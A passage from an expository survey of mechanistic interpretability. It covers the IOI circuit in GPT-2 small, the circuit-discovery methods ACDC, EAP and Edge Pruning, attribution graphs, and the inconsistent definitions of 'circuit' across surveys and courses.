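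Treating whole heads as units assumes that each head does only one thing. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, inspected the ten features most strongly associated with each head in GPT-2 small. All ten were closely related for only 14 of the 144 heads, so the researchers estimate that about 90 percent of heads do at least two different things. For example, head 10.2 is a backup name mover in the IOI circuit, but it also copies digits and helps complete web addresses.

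The circuit contains no MLP layers because the researchers never removed them when testing it. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first had little effect, but knocking out all of them except the first lowered the average logit difference to −1.1. The 26 heads therefore can't do the task without MLP layers whose role nobody had explained. Wang and colleagues report that the circuit alone keeps 87 percent of the logit difference, but they removed only the other heads to measure this.

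### Locating a head and explaining it

Path patching shows that a head matters for a behaviour, but not what the head computes. The companion post distinguishes finding the right nodes and edges from understanding what information moves between them. Names such as "name mover" combine the two, because they identify a set of heads and also describe what they do.

Patching the path from head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, to the logits raises the logit difference, so the head's direct contribution on these prompts favours "John" over "Mary". The result would be the same if the head suppressed all names, or suppressed whichever answer the model was most confident in. Wang and colleagues examined the head's attention and its OV matrix and concluded that it lowers the logits of names it attends to. They speculated that this makes the model's predictions less confident, to avoid a large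 loss when its answer is wrong.

McDougall and colleagues studied the same head on OpenWebText, a public replica of GPT-2's training data, and found a more general function, which they call copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 detects this prediction, attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more probable.

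The weights supported this account. For 85 percent of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that fall most. For 96 percent, a query built from the prediction of the token matches that token better than any other. The team then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's output remained.

So head 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" because other heads have already predicted "Mary", whether or not that is the right answer. This also explains why the head stopped working against the right answer after Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers, a change they had seen but not explained. This newer explanation of the head still leaves almost a quarter of its effect unaccounted for and doesn't predict how strongly the head will act in a given context. It also may not apply to every negative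 head. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the negative head in GPT-2 medium's IOI circuit seems to lower the logit of the repeated name, which helps the model.

Wang and colleagues could not say exactly what position signal the induction heads send to the S-inhibition heads, but expected it to be mainly the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Kissane and colleagues later found features that instead indicate whether the repeated name first appeared before or after the word "and".

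They tested this by replacing the outputs of the two attention layers that contain the induction heads, at the position of the second "John". When the replacements came from prompts with different names and extra text before and between the names, but the same order around "and", 93 percent of the logit difference remained, on a scale where zero ablation of the same outputs counts as 0 percent. When they came from prompts that differed only in using "alongside" instead of "and", 43 percent remained. The signal therefore depends on the wording of the templates, which researchers could not have learned from the list of heads.

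The study of GPT-2 medium suggests that the name "indirect object identification" is too specific, because it describes the prompts better than it describes what the circuit's heads compute. The model uses much of the same circuit in a task about coloured objects, and part of it appears to be a general procedure for copying one item from a list of options.

Researchers can test an explanation on new kinds of input. If the model finds the answer by excluding the repeated name, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, and the model then preferred "John" 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. This supports the general idea that the model relies on repetition. But on the prompts that repeated "Mary", the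 S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the researchers' account of the circuit did not cover. They also acknowledged that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) tries to explain the heads through their weights. It argues that the original study provided a blueprint of the circuit without explaining what its computations mean. The paper splits the weights of head 4.11, a previous-token head, into smaller components. Editing some of these components stopped the head from attending to the previous token at many positions. The paper also reports components that behave like induction on IOI prompts but score lower for their effect on the answer. A search for components that matter to the task could miss these, even though they perform the kind of computation the circuit is supposed to contain.

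Later evidence supports the connections between the classes better than it supports some of their roles. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) used a different method to rank the inputs to each head on 100 prompts. S-inhibition heads ranked first among the inputs to the name movers' queries but only tenth among the inputs to their keys, as the original study would suggest. However, the original test of the whole circuit didn't check these connections. Wang and colleagues ran the circuit by itself by knocking out the nodes outside it, and they left every connection between the remaining nodes in place, including ones their diagram doesn't show.

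## Circuits as subgraphs of the computational graph

A list of heads, such as the IOI circuit, specifies nodes but not which connections between them matter. Many later studies define a circuit by its connections instead. They start from the model's whole computational graph, $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes and $E$ is the set of edges (not the embedding node E of the earlier example). In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) draws an edge from one node to another if the second takes the first's output directly as an input. A circuit is a subgraph of $G$, and researchers look for a small one that accounts for a behaviour.

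*Zoom In* also defines a circuit as a computational subgraph, but the edges in that paper join features in adjacent layers and have fixed weights. An edge in $G$ can skip any number of layers and carries a vector that changes with the prompt. In $G$, the learned weights are inside the nodes. $G$ also contains every possible connection, whether or not the model uses it, so researchers have to find out by experiment which edges matter.

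Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, explain what it means to remove an edge. Node $i$ applies its function $f_i$ to the sum of the outputs $y_j$ of the earlier nodes:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \to i} y_j\Big).$$

To remove the edge $j \to i$, they patch it as described in the first section, replacing $y_j$ in this sum with $\tilde y_j$, the output of node $j$ when the full model runs on an altered prompt. To test a circuit, they do this for every edge outside it. The circuit never runs by itself, and its output depends on both the normal and the altered prompt.

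Some tests keep edges that are outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit in the nine-edge graph from the first section consists of E→A and A→O. An edge-level test keeps only those two edges. A source-level test keeps every edge that leaves a node with an outgoing circuit edge. Here those nodes are E and A, so the test keeps six of the nine edges. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that source-level tests could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. They use "circuit" for a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance on a task, and they accept that the subgraph depends on the method used to find it.

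### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that several circuit studies had followed the same three steps. First, the researchers in those studies chose a behaviour, prompts and a metric. Second, they decided what to treat as a node. Third, they repeatedly patched activations to remove whatever wasn't needed for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step.

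The algorithm compares predictions using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero if the two are identical. $D(H)$ is the average KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of a subgraph $H$.

1. Start with $H$ equal to the whole graph $G$.
2. Go through the nodes from the output back to the input, and at each node go through the edges that enter it.
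3. Remove an edge and measure how much $D(H)$ rises. If the rise is smaller than a threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.

Take a graph with four edges, E→A, E→B, A→O and B→O, and a model that only chooses between "Mary" and "John". On the normal prompt, head A contributes 2.0 to the logit difference and head B contributes 0.5. On the altered prompt, both contribute nothing. The full model gives "Mary" a probability of 92 percent, which falls to 88 percent without B→O. ACDC then runs as follows at two thresholds:

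| Edge, in order of testing | Rise in $D$, $\tau = 0.005$ | Result | Rise in $D$, $\tau = 0.05$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B→O | 0.01 | Keep | 0.01 | Remove |
| A→O | 0.24 | Keep | 0.41 | Keep |
| E→B | 0.01 | Keep | 0 | Remove |
| E→A | 0.24 | Keep | 0.41 | Keep |

At the lower threshold, ACDC keeps all four edges. At the higher one, it removes B→O first, and removing E→B then has no further effect because B no longer has a route to the output, which leaves E→A→O as the circuit. At a threshold of 0.5, ACDC would remove every edge. The model is the same each time, so whether head B belongs to the circuit depends only on the threshold.

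The threshold limits how much each removal can raise the divergence, but not the total increase. If ACDC removed 30,000 edges and each removal raised the divergence by 0.0001, the divergence would reach 3, far higher than in any row of the table.

The order in which ACDC tests edges can also change which circuit it finds. Suppose the output were the same whether one head or both supplied the normal signal. If ACDC tested B→O first, it would find no effect and remove that edge, and would then have to keep A→O. Testing A→O first would leave B→O in the circuit instead. Conmy and colleagues normally tested later layers first, and in one case the order changed their results. Bayat Makou and colleagues also got different subgraphs from repeated ACDC runs on the same kind of input.

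On the task in which GPT-2 small compares numbers, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. It did less well on the IOI task, where it missed the negative name movers when the metric was the logit difference. These heads lower the logit difference, so removing them does not hurt that metric. With KL divergence as the metric, ACDC found them only at very small thresholds.

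The replacement values could matter even more than the threshold. Conmy and colleagues also tried ACDC on two tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs, so the correct circuits were known. ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it used zero ablation, but did poorly on both when it used values from altered inputs.

### Estimating the effect of every edge at once

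ACDC reruns the model for every edge it tests. CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code, has 3.88 million edges when researchers divide it into the same kinds of node. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) proposed a faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effects of all edges from two forward passes and one backward pass.

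The backward pass computes gradients, which give the rate at which a metric $L$ changes as each activation changes. If an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the normal prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the altered one, the estimated effect of replacing the first with the second is

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion, which assumes that the metric keeps changing at its initial rate from one value to the other. EAP averages the score over pairs of prompts, ranks the edges by its absolute value and keeps the top $k$. The researcher chooses $k$ instead of a threshold.

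In the four-edge graph, if $L$ is the logit difference, the estimates for A→O and B→O are exactly 2.0 and 0.5, because the output node only adds up what it receives. If $L$ is the KL divergence, every edge gets a score of zero, because the intact model's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where all gradients are zero. Syed and colleagues therefore had to use other metrics.

EAP's estimates become less accurate when an edge leads into something nonlinear. Syed and colleagues compared its scores with real patching in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The scores explained only 27 percent of the variance in the real effects, and they concluded that EAP overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. Even so, EAP matched circuits found by hand better overall than ACDC did. They found that running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked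 better than EAP alone.

EAP scores each edge as if all the others stayed in place. When either of two heads is enough to produce the output, a small change to one has no effect, so both edges score zero and EAP may discard both, whereas ACDC would keep one. A later version, EAP-IG, reduces this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the embeddings of the altered and normal prompts. Near the altered prompt, neither head supplies its full signal, so both edges can affect the output and receive nonzero scores.

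### Learning which edges to keep

Bhaskar and colleagues treat the search as an optimisation problem. For a chosen level of sparsity, they look for the circuit whose predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the full model's. Their method, Edge Pruning, gives each edge a number $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1, called a mask, which mixes the normal and altered values:

$$y_i = f_i\Big(\sum_{j \to i} \big[z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde y_j\big]\Big).$$

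A mask of 1 keeps the edge and a mask of 0 removes it. Training adjusts all the masks together while the model's weights stay fixed, and a penalty pushes the masks towards the target sparsity. At the end, the researchers round every mask to 0 or 1. Masking edges can give each node a different mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store those outputs separately instead of adding them up in one residual stream, which takes more memory.

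Because the masks change together, the method can account for interactions that EAP ignores. On an IOI dataset with many templates, Edge Pruning found a circuit that reproduced the model's predictions as well as the next-best method's circuit did, with 2.65 times fewer edges. The team evaluated circuits on held-out prompts, whereas earlier studies had generally used the same prompts to find and evaluate them.

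Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which they prompted to evaluate logical expressions with either an instruction or a few worked examples. For each type of prompt, they found a circuit with about 0.04 percent of the model's edges, roughly 1,500, that matched the full model's performance. The two circuits shared 62.7 percent of the smaller one's edges, and each performed well on the other type of prompt.

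A quick method can narrow the search for a slower one. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) uses EAP to discard most edges and then trains masks on the rest. EAP has to leave enough edges to keep components that work together but have low individual scores, such as the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit.

### What counts as a node

All of these algorithms need a graph before they can start, and the choice of nodes changes its size enormously. For GPT-2 small, the possibilities include:

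| Nodes | Number of edges | What a circuit can show |
|---|---|---|
| Whole attention and MLP layers | 325 | Which layers use the output of which others |
| Heads and MLP layers | 11,611 | Which heads use the output of which others |
| The same, with separate query, key and value inputs for each head | 32,491 | Whether one head affects where another attends or what it copies |
| The same, with every MLP layer split into neurons | About 633 million | Which neurons are involved |
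| Features | Depends on the autoencoder or transcoder | Which properties of the input affect which others |

The explanation of the IOI circuit needs separate query, key and value inputs for each head. The S-inhibition heads matter because they change the name movers' queries. If each head were a single node, an edge from head 7.3 to head 9.6 would not show whether head 7.3 affects where head 9.6 attends or what it copies from there. Researchers can also make a separate node for each token position, as Wang and colleagues did. Bayat Makou and colleagues did not, so their circuits can't show whether an edge matters only at some positions.

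A circuit's size is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the graph. A 68-edge circuit among heads and MLP layers may involve thousands of neurons, while 68 edges among neurons may cover a small part of what one MLP layer does. Barez and colleagues add that the checks researchers need to make depend on the type of node. Researchers who use heads have to test and explain what each head does, and those who use transcoder features also have to show that the transcoder imitates the model well.

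### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) draw graphs of features for one output on one prompt. They call them attribution graphs. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The method has four main steps:

1. Replace the output of every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction. This gives a replacement model.
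2. Adapt the replacement model to one prompt. Copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, hold them fixed, and add an error term wherever the transcoder's reconstruction differs from the true MLP output.
3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the possible outputs, and compute the strength of each edge.
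4. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.

The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between the two. The virtual weight sums over all paths through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits, with the attention patterns held fixed. Since the second step removed every nonlinearity between features, each feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges. In effect, an attribution graph multiplies the edges of a weight-level circuit by the activations on one prompt, so it applies only to that prompt.

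The model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this output, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote the right letter in each position, and these lead to features for saying "DAG". When the researchers reversed the sign of each word's features in the original model, the corresponding letter features weakened.

A similar test on the sum 36 + 59 gave a less consistent result. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. If suppressing the features for a final 9 had likewise made it add 6 and 6, the answer would have been 92, but the model answered 91.

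As with ACDC, a cutoff determines the size of the pruned graph. Even for a short prompt, the unpruned graph can have millions of edges. For another acronym, pruning left between 27 and 236 nodes, depending on the cutoff.

The replacement model only approximates the original. Without prompt-specific adjustments, the best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The researchers chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80 percent confident. With the adjustments, the outputs match exactly, but only because the error terms make up any difference. To test whether the two models compute the output in the same way, the researchers changed activations in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew significantly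 over further layers.

Attribution graphs omit several parts of the original model's computation:

- **Attention patterns.** The graph shows what heads copy but not why they attend where they do. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", it traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show the induction circuit that finds the name by matching the two occurrences of "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, it traces the answer "B" to features on that option, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct.
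- **Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct.** Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so tracing stops when it reaches them. For a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace why the model refused.
- **Inactive features.** The model may answer a question because other features have suppressed a "can't answer" feature. The suppressed feature is inactive, so by default it doesn't appear in the graph.
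- **Steps that the transcoder merges.** On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, a graph from ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder replaced the chain with features in the first layer. This is easier to read, but if the original model really works through the chain, the graph is wrong about how it does so.

The team's experiments with changed features don't test the attention part of the explanation either, because they also hold the attention patterns fixed.

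### Circuits for a task and circuits for one prompt

The IOI circuit and most circuits from ACDC are task-level circuits, because researchers average an edge's effect over many prompts. Researchers must also choose which prompts to treat as one task. Sun divided addition problems into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each operand. For each subtask, he measured how much ablating each edge of Gemma 2 2B changed the model's performance. He kept all the edges with their scores, called the result a soft circuit, and compared the edge rankings for two subtasks.

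Sun treated two subtasks as equivalent if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, which gave about five groups. Problems with a longer first number were in a different group from those with a longer second number. The model's accuracy also differed between these groups, sometimes by more than 20 percentage points when the two lengths were swapped. But at a cutoff of 0.4 all the subtasks formed one group, and at a cutoff close to 1 each formed its own. So although Sun's method needs no threshold for edges, the number of addition circuits it finds depends on the correlation cutoff.

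A query-level circuit is supposed to explain the model's response to one prompt. An attribution graph does this in a replacement model, whereas *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) looks for such circuits among the heads and MLP layers of the original model. Wu and Barez first tried scoring edges on a single prompt with EAP-IG. For IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, the resulting 1,000-edge circuits recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A task-level circuit of the same size recovered about 65 percent over the whole dataset. Wu and Barez attribute the difference to interactions between edges and to noise in the gradients, which averaging over many prompts reduces.

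They noticed that scores from a paraphrase sometimes gave a better circuit for the original prompt than the prompt's own scores did. Their method, Best-of-N sampling, makes use of this. It scores the edges separately on the prompt and, usually, nine paraphrases, builds a circuit from each set of scores, and tests all ten circuits on the original prompt. It then keeps the one with the highest value of

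$$\text{NDF} = 1 - \min\left(\left|\frac{L_M(q) - L_C(q)}{L_M(q) - L_M(q')}\right|,\ 1\right).$$

Here $L_M(q)$ and $L_C(q)$ are the metric's values for the model and the circuit on the prompt $q$, and $L_M(q')$ is its value for the model on an altered prompt $q'$. NDF stands for normalised deviation faithfulness. If the model scores 0.5 on the normal prompt and 0 on the altered one, a circuit that scores either 0.3 or 0.7 on the normal prompt has an NDF of 0.6, because overshooting counts as much as undershooting.

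Wu and Barez applied this to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Circuits of 5,000 edges, 1.3 percent of the model's total, reached an average NDF of 0.6. Circuits found by scoring edges on the single prompt needed about 200,000 edges, or 52 percent, to reach the same level. The comparison somewhat favours Best-of-N, because it chooses among ten circuits using the same measure and prompt it is then judged on, so adding paraphrases can never lower its result.

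Some of the circuits may therefore produce the right value by coincidence. To check this, the researchers compared a task-level IOI circuit with the circuits that Best-of-N had built for one randomly chosen prompt. Each circuit had 500 edges. All of them shared 66 edges, whereas two random sets of that size would share about eight. This suggests a common core, but each of the other 434 edges in a circuit was missing from at least one other circuit.

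In another experiment, circuits with a higher NDF were also more useful for changing the model's behaviour. For 32 prompts on which GPT-2 small showed a strong gender bias, Wu and Barez used sparse autoencoders to find gender-related features in the best and worst of ten circuits. Setting those features to zero reduced the bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the best circuits and 0.23 for the worst. The researchers used the autoencoders only to interpret circuits they had already found, so reconstruction errors could not affect which edges the circuits contained.

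## How glossaries, surveys and courses define a circuit

Researchers use "circuit" to mean features joined by weights, lists of components, or subgraphs of a computational graph. Glossaries, surveys and courses explain the word to people new to the research. Most start with a single definition, but the circuits they then describe often don't fit it.

### The definitions compared

Two of the definitions are close to the one in *Zoom In*, and neither mentions a task. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) defines circuits as "sub-graphs of the network, consisting of features and the weights connecting them". In his 2022 glossary, Nanda defines a circuit as the weights and nonlinearities that turn a set of earlier features into a set of later ones. He adds that, intuitively, a circuit does "some understandable computation", though the intermediate steps need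 not be interpretable features.

Other texts define a circuit by what it does. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) define it as a subset of a model's components that interact to solve a task. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, defines circuits as subgraphs that implement specific algorithmic functions, and adds that researchers look for minimal subnetworks responsible for particular behaviours. Northeastern University's course page *Week 8* gives the strictest definition: "a minimal, faithful subgraph of the network that implements a specific behavior".

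Several texts combine the two approaches. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) treats features as nodes and weighted connections as edges, and defines a circuit as a subgraph responsible for specific behaviours. It credits this definition to *Zoom In*, which did not tie circuits to behaviours. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) first defines a circuit as features linked by weights, then gives two more definitions in the same paragraph. Barez and colleagues allow nodes to be components or features, and edges to be flows of information or transformations.

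*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure instead. Researchers choose a task and a dataset, represent the model as a graph, find the part relevant to the task, work out what each node or edge in it does, and test the result.

In the table below, "no" means the definition doesn't include the condition. "Later" means the text treats the condition as something to check or work out after researchers have found a subgraph.

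| Text | Nodes | Edges | Tied to a task? | Minimal? | Sufficient? | Understandable to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda | Features at the start and end | Weights and nonlinearities | No | No | No | Yes |
| Bereska and Gavves | Features | Weights | No | No | No | No |
| Rai and colleagues | Features, or components | Weights, or activations | Yes, except in studies of one component | Later | Later | Features yes, components later |
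| Ferrando and colleagues | Components | Connections between components | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Components or autoencoder features | "Abstract weights" | Yes | Later | Later | Later |
| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | Features, or neurons | Weights | In one definition of three | In one definition of three | No | Features yes |
| Naseem | Not specified | Not specified | A function, or a behaviour | As an aim | Later | No |
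| Barez and colleagues | Components or features | Information flow or transformation | A computation, or a behaviour | As an aim | Later | Later |
| Northeastern University | Components | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes, as "faithful" | No |

Only the Northeastern University course makes minimality and faithfulness part of the definition, so under its definition nothing unfaithful can be a circuit. Sharkey and colleagues, however, write that some early circuits turned out to be unfaithful, which makes sense if a circuit is whatever the procedure produces.

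Texts that define circuits in terms of features can still differ on whether people must be able to understand a circuit. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property that humans can interpret. Bereska and Gavves define it as a unit of representation that can't be broken down into simpler independent factors, and argue that some features may mean nothing to people. They give a possible example in adversarial images, which fool a network with changes too small for people to notice. A subgraph made of such features would be a circuit under Bereska and Gavves's definition but not under that of Rai and colleagues.

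The word "responsible", which several of the definitions use, is also ambiguous. It could mean that the behaviour survives when only the circuit is kept, or that it fails when the circuit is removed. The IOI circuit's name movers are responsible for the answer in that they help produce it in the intact model, but the model can still produce it without them because backup heads take over.

Some teaching materials rely more on an example than on a definition. In the IOI tutorial for TransformerLens, a software library for studying language models, the first step is to choose a capability to reverse engineer. Students in ARENA, a training course for people entering AI safety research, work through the IOI study. According to *How ARENA Course Material Gets Made*, these exercises are meant to introduce the key ideas of circuits research. Someone who starts with either will probably assume that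 a circuit always belongs to a task.

The same assumption can affect how a text tells the field's history. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery*, another course page, says that work before 2022 mostly studied particular features or neurons rather than the end-to-end circuit for a task. That is fair if circuits run from a model's input to its output, but it leaves out the curve circuit, which Olah and colleagues called a circuit in 2020. In *Circuits*, an online textbook chapter, Tsugrii (2025) defines circuits more broadly, as subnetworks that perform identifiable computations, which would include the curve circuit. The chapter's example from a real language model is again IOI.

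### Definitions that change within a text

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka first describe circuits as features linked by weights, and in the next sentence as minimal subgraphs responsible for performing a given task. Their example is a curve detector connected to later neurons that represent more complex features. But nobody has shown that the curve detectors and their connections are a minimal subgraph for classifying photographs, which is the task of InceptionV1, the model that contains them.

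Their formal definition then drops the task and replaces features with neurons. It represents the network as a graph $G = (V, E)$ of neurons joined by weighted edges, and defines a circuit as

$$C = (V_C, E_C), \qquad V_C \subseteq V, \quad E_C \subseteq E,$$

where $C$ "encapsulates a coherent computational process". Every subgraph satisfies the two mathematical conditions, including the whole network. Only the phrase about a coherent process separates a circuit from any other set of neurons and edges.

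Replacing features with neurons can change the graph considerably. In the earlier example of interference weights, three features share two neurons. All nine edges between features have nonzero weights, but only two of the four edges between neurons do, so the same underlying weights give a much simpler circuit when drawn with neurons.

The neuron graph also doesn't represent attention well, because a head's connections between positions are not fixed weights. The IOI circuit therefore doesn't fit the formal definition unless one extends it.

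Rai and colleagues explain that researchers first used "circuit" for connections between features, later for connections between the outputs of components, and in some cases for the flow of information in general. They include all of this research as long as it aims to find pathways between components or features. Their formal definition has features as nodes and weighted connections as edges, but their first example, the induction circuit, uses the broader meaning, with the outputs of two heads as nodes and activations as edges.

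They also include studies that interpret a single component, ideally in a way that holds across tasks. McDougall and colleagues' study of head 10.7, which suppresses copying on ordinary text as well as on IOI prompts, would qualify. That study does not examine a pathway and is not limited to one behaviour, so on this view a study can belong to circuit research without finding a circuit.

Barez and colleagues distinguish a mechanism from a circuit. The mechanism is whatever organisation of activations and transformations produces a behaviour, and the circuit is a subgraph that can describe it. A circuit can therefore describe a real mechanism poorly. They also point out that mechanisms can be described in other ways. In the 1990s, for example, researchers grouped the internal states of recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time, and described how the network moved from one state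 to another.

The survey gives two examples of circuits. One is the induction circuit, whose two connected heads form a subgraph. The other is "QK circuits", which the survey describes as interactions between queries and keys that prioritise specific token positions. A QK circuit can fit the definition if the nodes are features at two positions that together determine how much a head attends from one to the other. But in a graph whose nodes are heads, a QK matrix is only part of one node.

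Barez and colleagues describe one branch of the research as a search for minimal sets of components that are sufficient to reproduce a behaviour. They later write that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variance in behaviour. Most circuits therefore fall short of the goal of that search, but the survey still calls them circuits. In its account of ACDC, the discovered circuit is the subgraph that remains after pruning.

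Naseem moves from functions to behaviours within two sentences, but the two are different. Choosing "Mary" is a behaviour, and the IOI circuit produces it by combining several functions, such as detecting a repeated name and copying another one. Induction heads perform one function that can contribute to many behaviours. A circuit for a function will therefore often have different boundaries from a circuit for a behaviour.

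Later in the same survey, Naseem also uses "circuit" for something that stores information, writing that models trained mainly on English text develop circuits that "robustly encode Western ethical frameworks". This describes what a model represents but doesn't identify a computation. Elsewhere Naseem warns that being able to read information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. Likewise, a subgraph can encode a moral framework without affecting any of the model's moral judgements.

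Bereska and Gavves cite the IOI circuit as progress in circuit analysis, but it doesn't meet their definition, which requires a circuit's nodes to be features that can't be broken down further. The IOI circuit's nodes are attention heads, most of which probably do more than one thing and so can be broken down.

The Northeastern University course begins with its strict definition, but its tutorial describes a circuit as a computational subgraph that implements an algorithm or behaviour. The tests for minimality and faithfulness come at the end of its workflow. In one exercise, students look for the heads that GPT-2 or a similar model uses to recognise puns. They take the five heads with the highest EAP-IG scores as a "candidate" circuit, then measure how much of the effect those heads account for. Calling the heads a "candidate" before testing them makes clear that they may fail. The number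 five is chosen for convenience, and the course also asks students whether puns have a compact circuit at all.

### Five cases

Five cases show where the definitions disagree: the curve-detector neurons and weights in InceptionV1, the QK matrix of a single head, the 26 IOI heads with their labels, a pruned list of edges whose nodes nobody has interpreted, and an attribution graph for one prompt.

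| Case | Would call it a circuit | Would not | Depends on the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve-detector weights | Nanda; Bereska and Gavves; Kowalska and Kwaśnicka; Naseem; Barez and colleagues | Sharkey and colleagues; Northeastern University | Rai and colleagues; Ferrando and colleagues |
| One head's QK matrix | Barez and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues; Sharkey and colleagues; Northeastern University | Nanda; Bereska and Gavves; Rai and colleagues; Kowalska and Kwaśnicka; Naseem |
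| Labelled IOI heads | Nanda; Rai and colleagues; Ferrando and colleagues; Sharkey and colleagues; Naseem; Barez and colleagues; Northeastern University | – | Bereska and Gavves; Kowalska and Kwaśnicka |
| Pruned edges without labels | Rai and colleagues; Ferrando and colleagues; Barez and colleagues | Bereska and Gavves | Nanda; Sharkey and colleagues; Kowalska and Kwaśnicka; Naseem; Northeastern University |
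| Attribution graph for one prompt | Rai and colleagues; Barez and colleagues | Ferrando and colleagues; Sharkey and colleagues; Northeastern University | Nanda; Bereska and Gavves; Kowalska and Kwaśnicka; Naseem |

**Curve-detector weights.** Nanda lists curve circuits among the well-understood examples. He separates them from end-to-end circuits, such as IOI and induction, because a curve circuit ends at a neuron inside the model instead of at its output. For the same reason, curve circuits are hard to fit into definitions based on tasks. Sharkey and colleagues' procedure begins with a task that the model performs and a dataset for it, and the curve researchers had neither. Whether a curve circuit meets the definitions of Rai and colleagues and Ferrando and colleagues depends on whether detecting a curve counts as a behaviour or a task. The curve circuit also fails the strict Northeastern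 definition, because the researchers left out many small weights without knowing how much those weights contributed.

The definitions disagree about whether one head's QK matrix is a circuit. Only Barez and colleagues list QK circuits as an example. The task-based definitions exclude the matrix because it isn't tied to a particular task. It might fit the definitions based on features and weights if one uses the version that Elhage and colleagues extended to the vocabulary, because its entries connect pairs of tokens, which are interpretable features. However, each entry is an attention score, which is not obviously a feature, and nobody has selected a part of the matrix that does something in particular. Naseem's definition would apply only if the head performed a specific function.

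The texts come closest to agreeing on the labelled IOI heads, but for different reasons. Ferrando and colleagues count the heads as a circuit because they solve the task together. For Nanda, it also matters that people can follow what the heads compute. The Northeastern course uses the IOI circuit as its main case study, so its students should expect the circuit to be minimal and faithful. If later experiments showed that the labels were wrong but the list of heads was right, Ferrando and colleagues would still count the heads as a circuit, while Nanda would have reason to reconsider.

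Barez and colleagues count whatever edges ACDC leaves after pruning as a circuit, even if they are unlabelled. Sharkey and colleagues would consider the work unfinished, because methods like ACDC find the relevant subgraph but do not describe what its parts do. Rai and colleagues similarly distinguish localisation, which identifies the parts that matter, from interpretation, which explains them. But their definition requires only a subgraph responsible for the behaviour, so a list of edges could qualify after localisation alone.

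Nanda's answer is harder to determine. He expects a model's inputs and outputs to be interpretable already, so a pruned subgraph that runs from the tokens to the logits begins and ends with interpretable features. Whether it counts as a circuit then depends on what "understandable" means. An unlabelled list of edges isn't a circuit if someone must already understand the computation, but if it is enough that someone could understand it one day, it is hard to exclude any subgraph.

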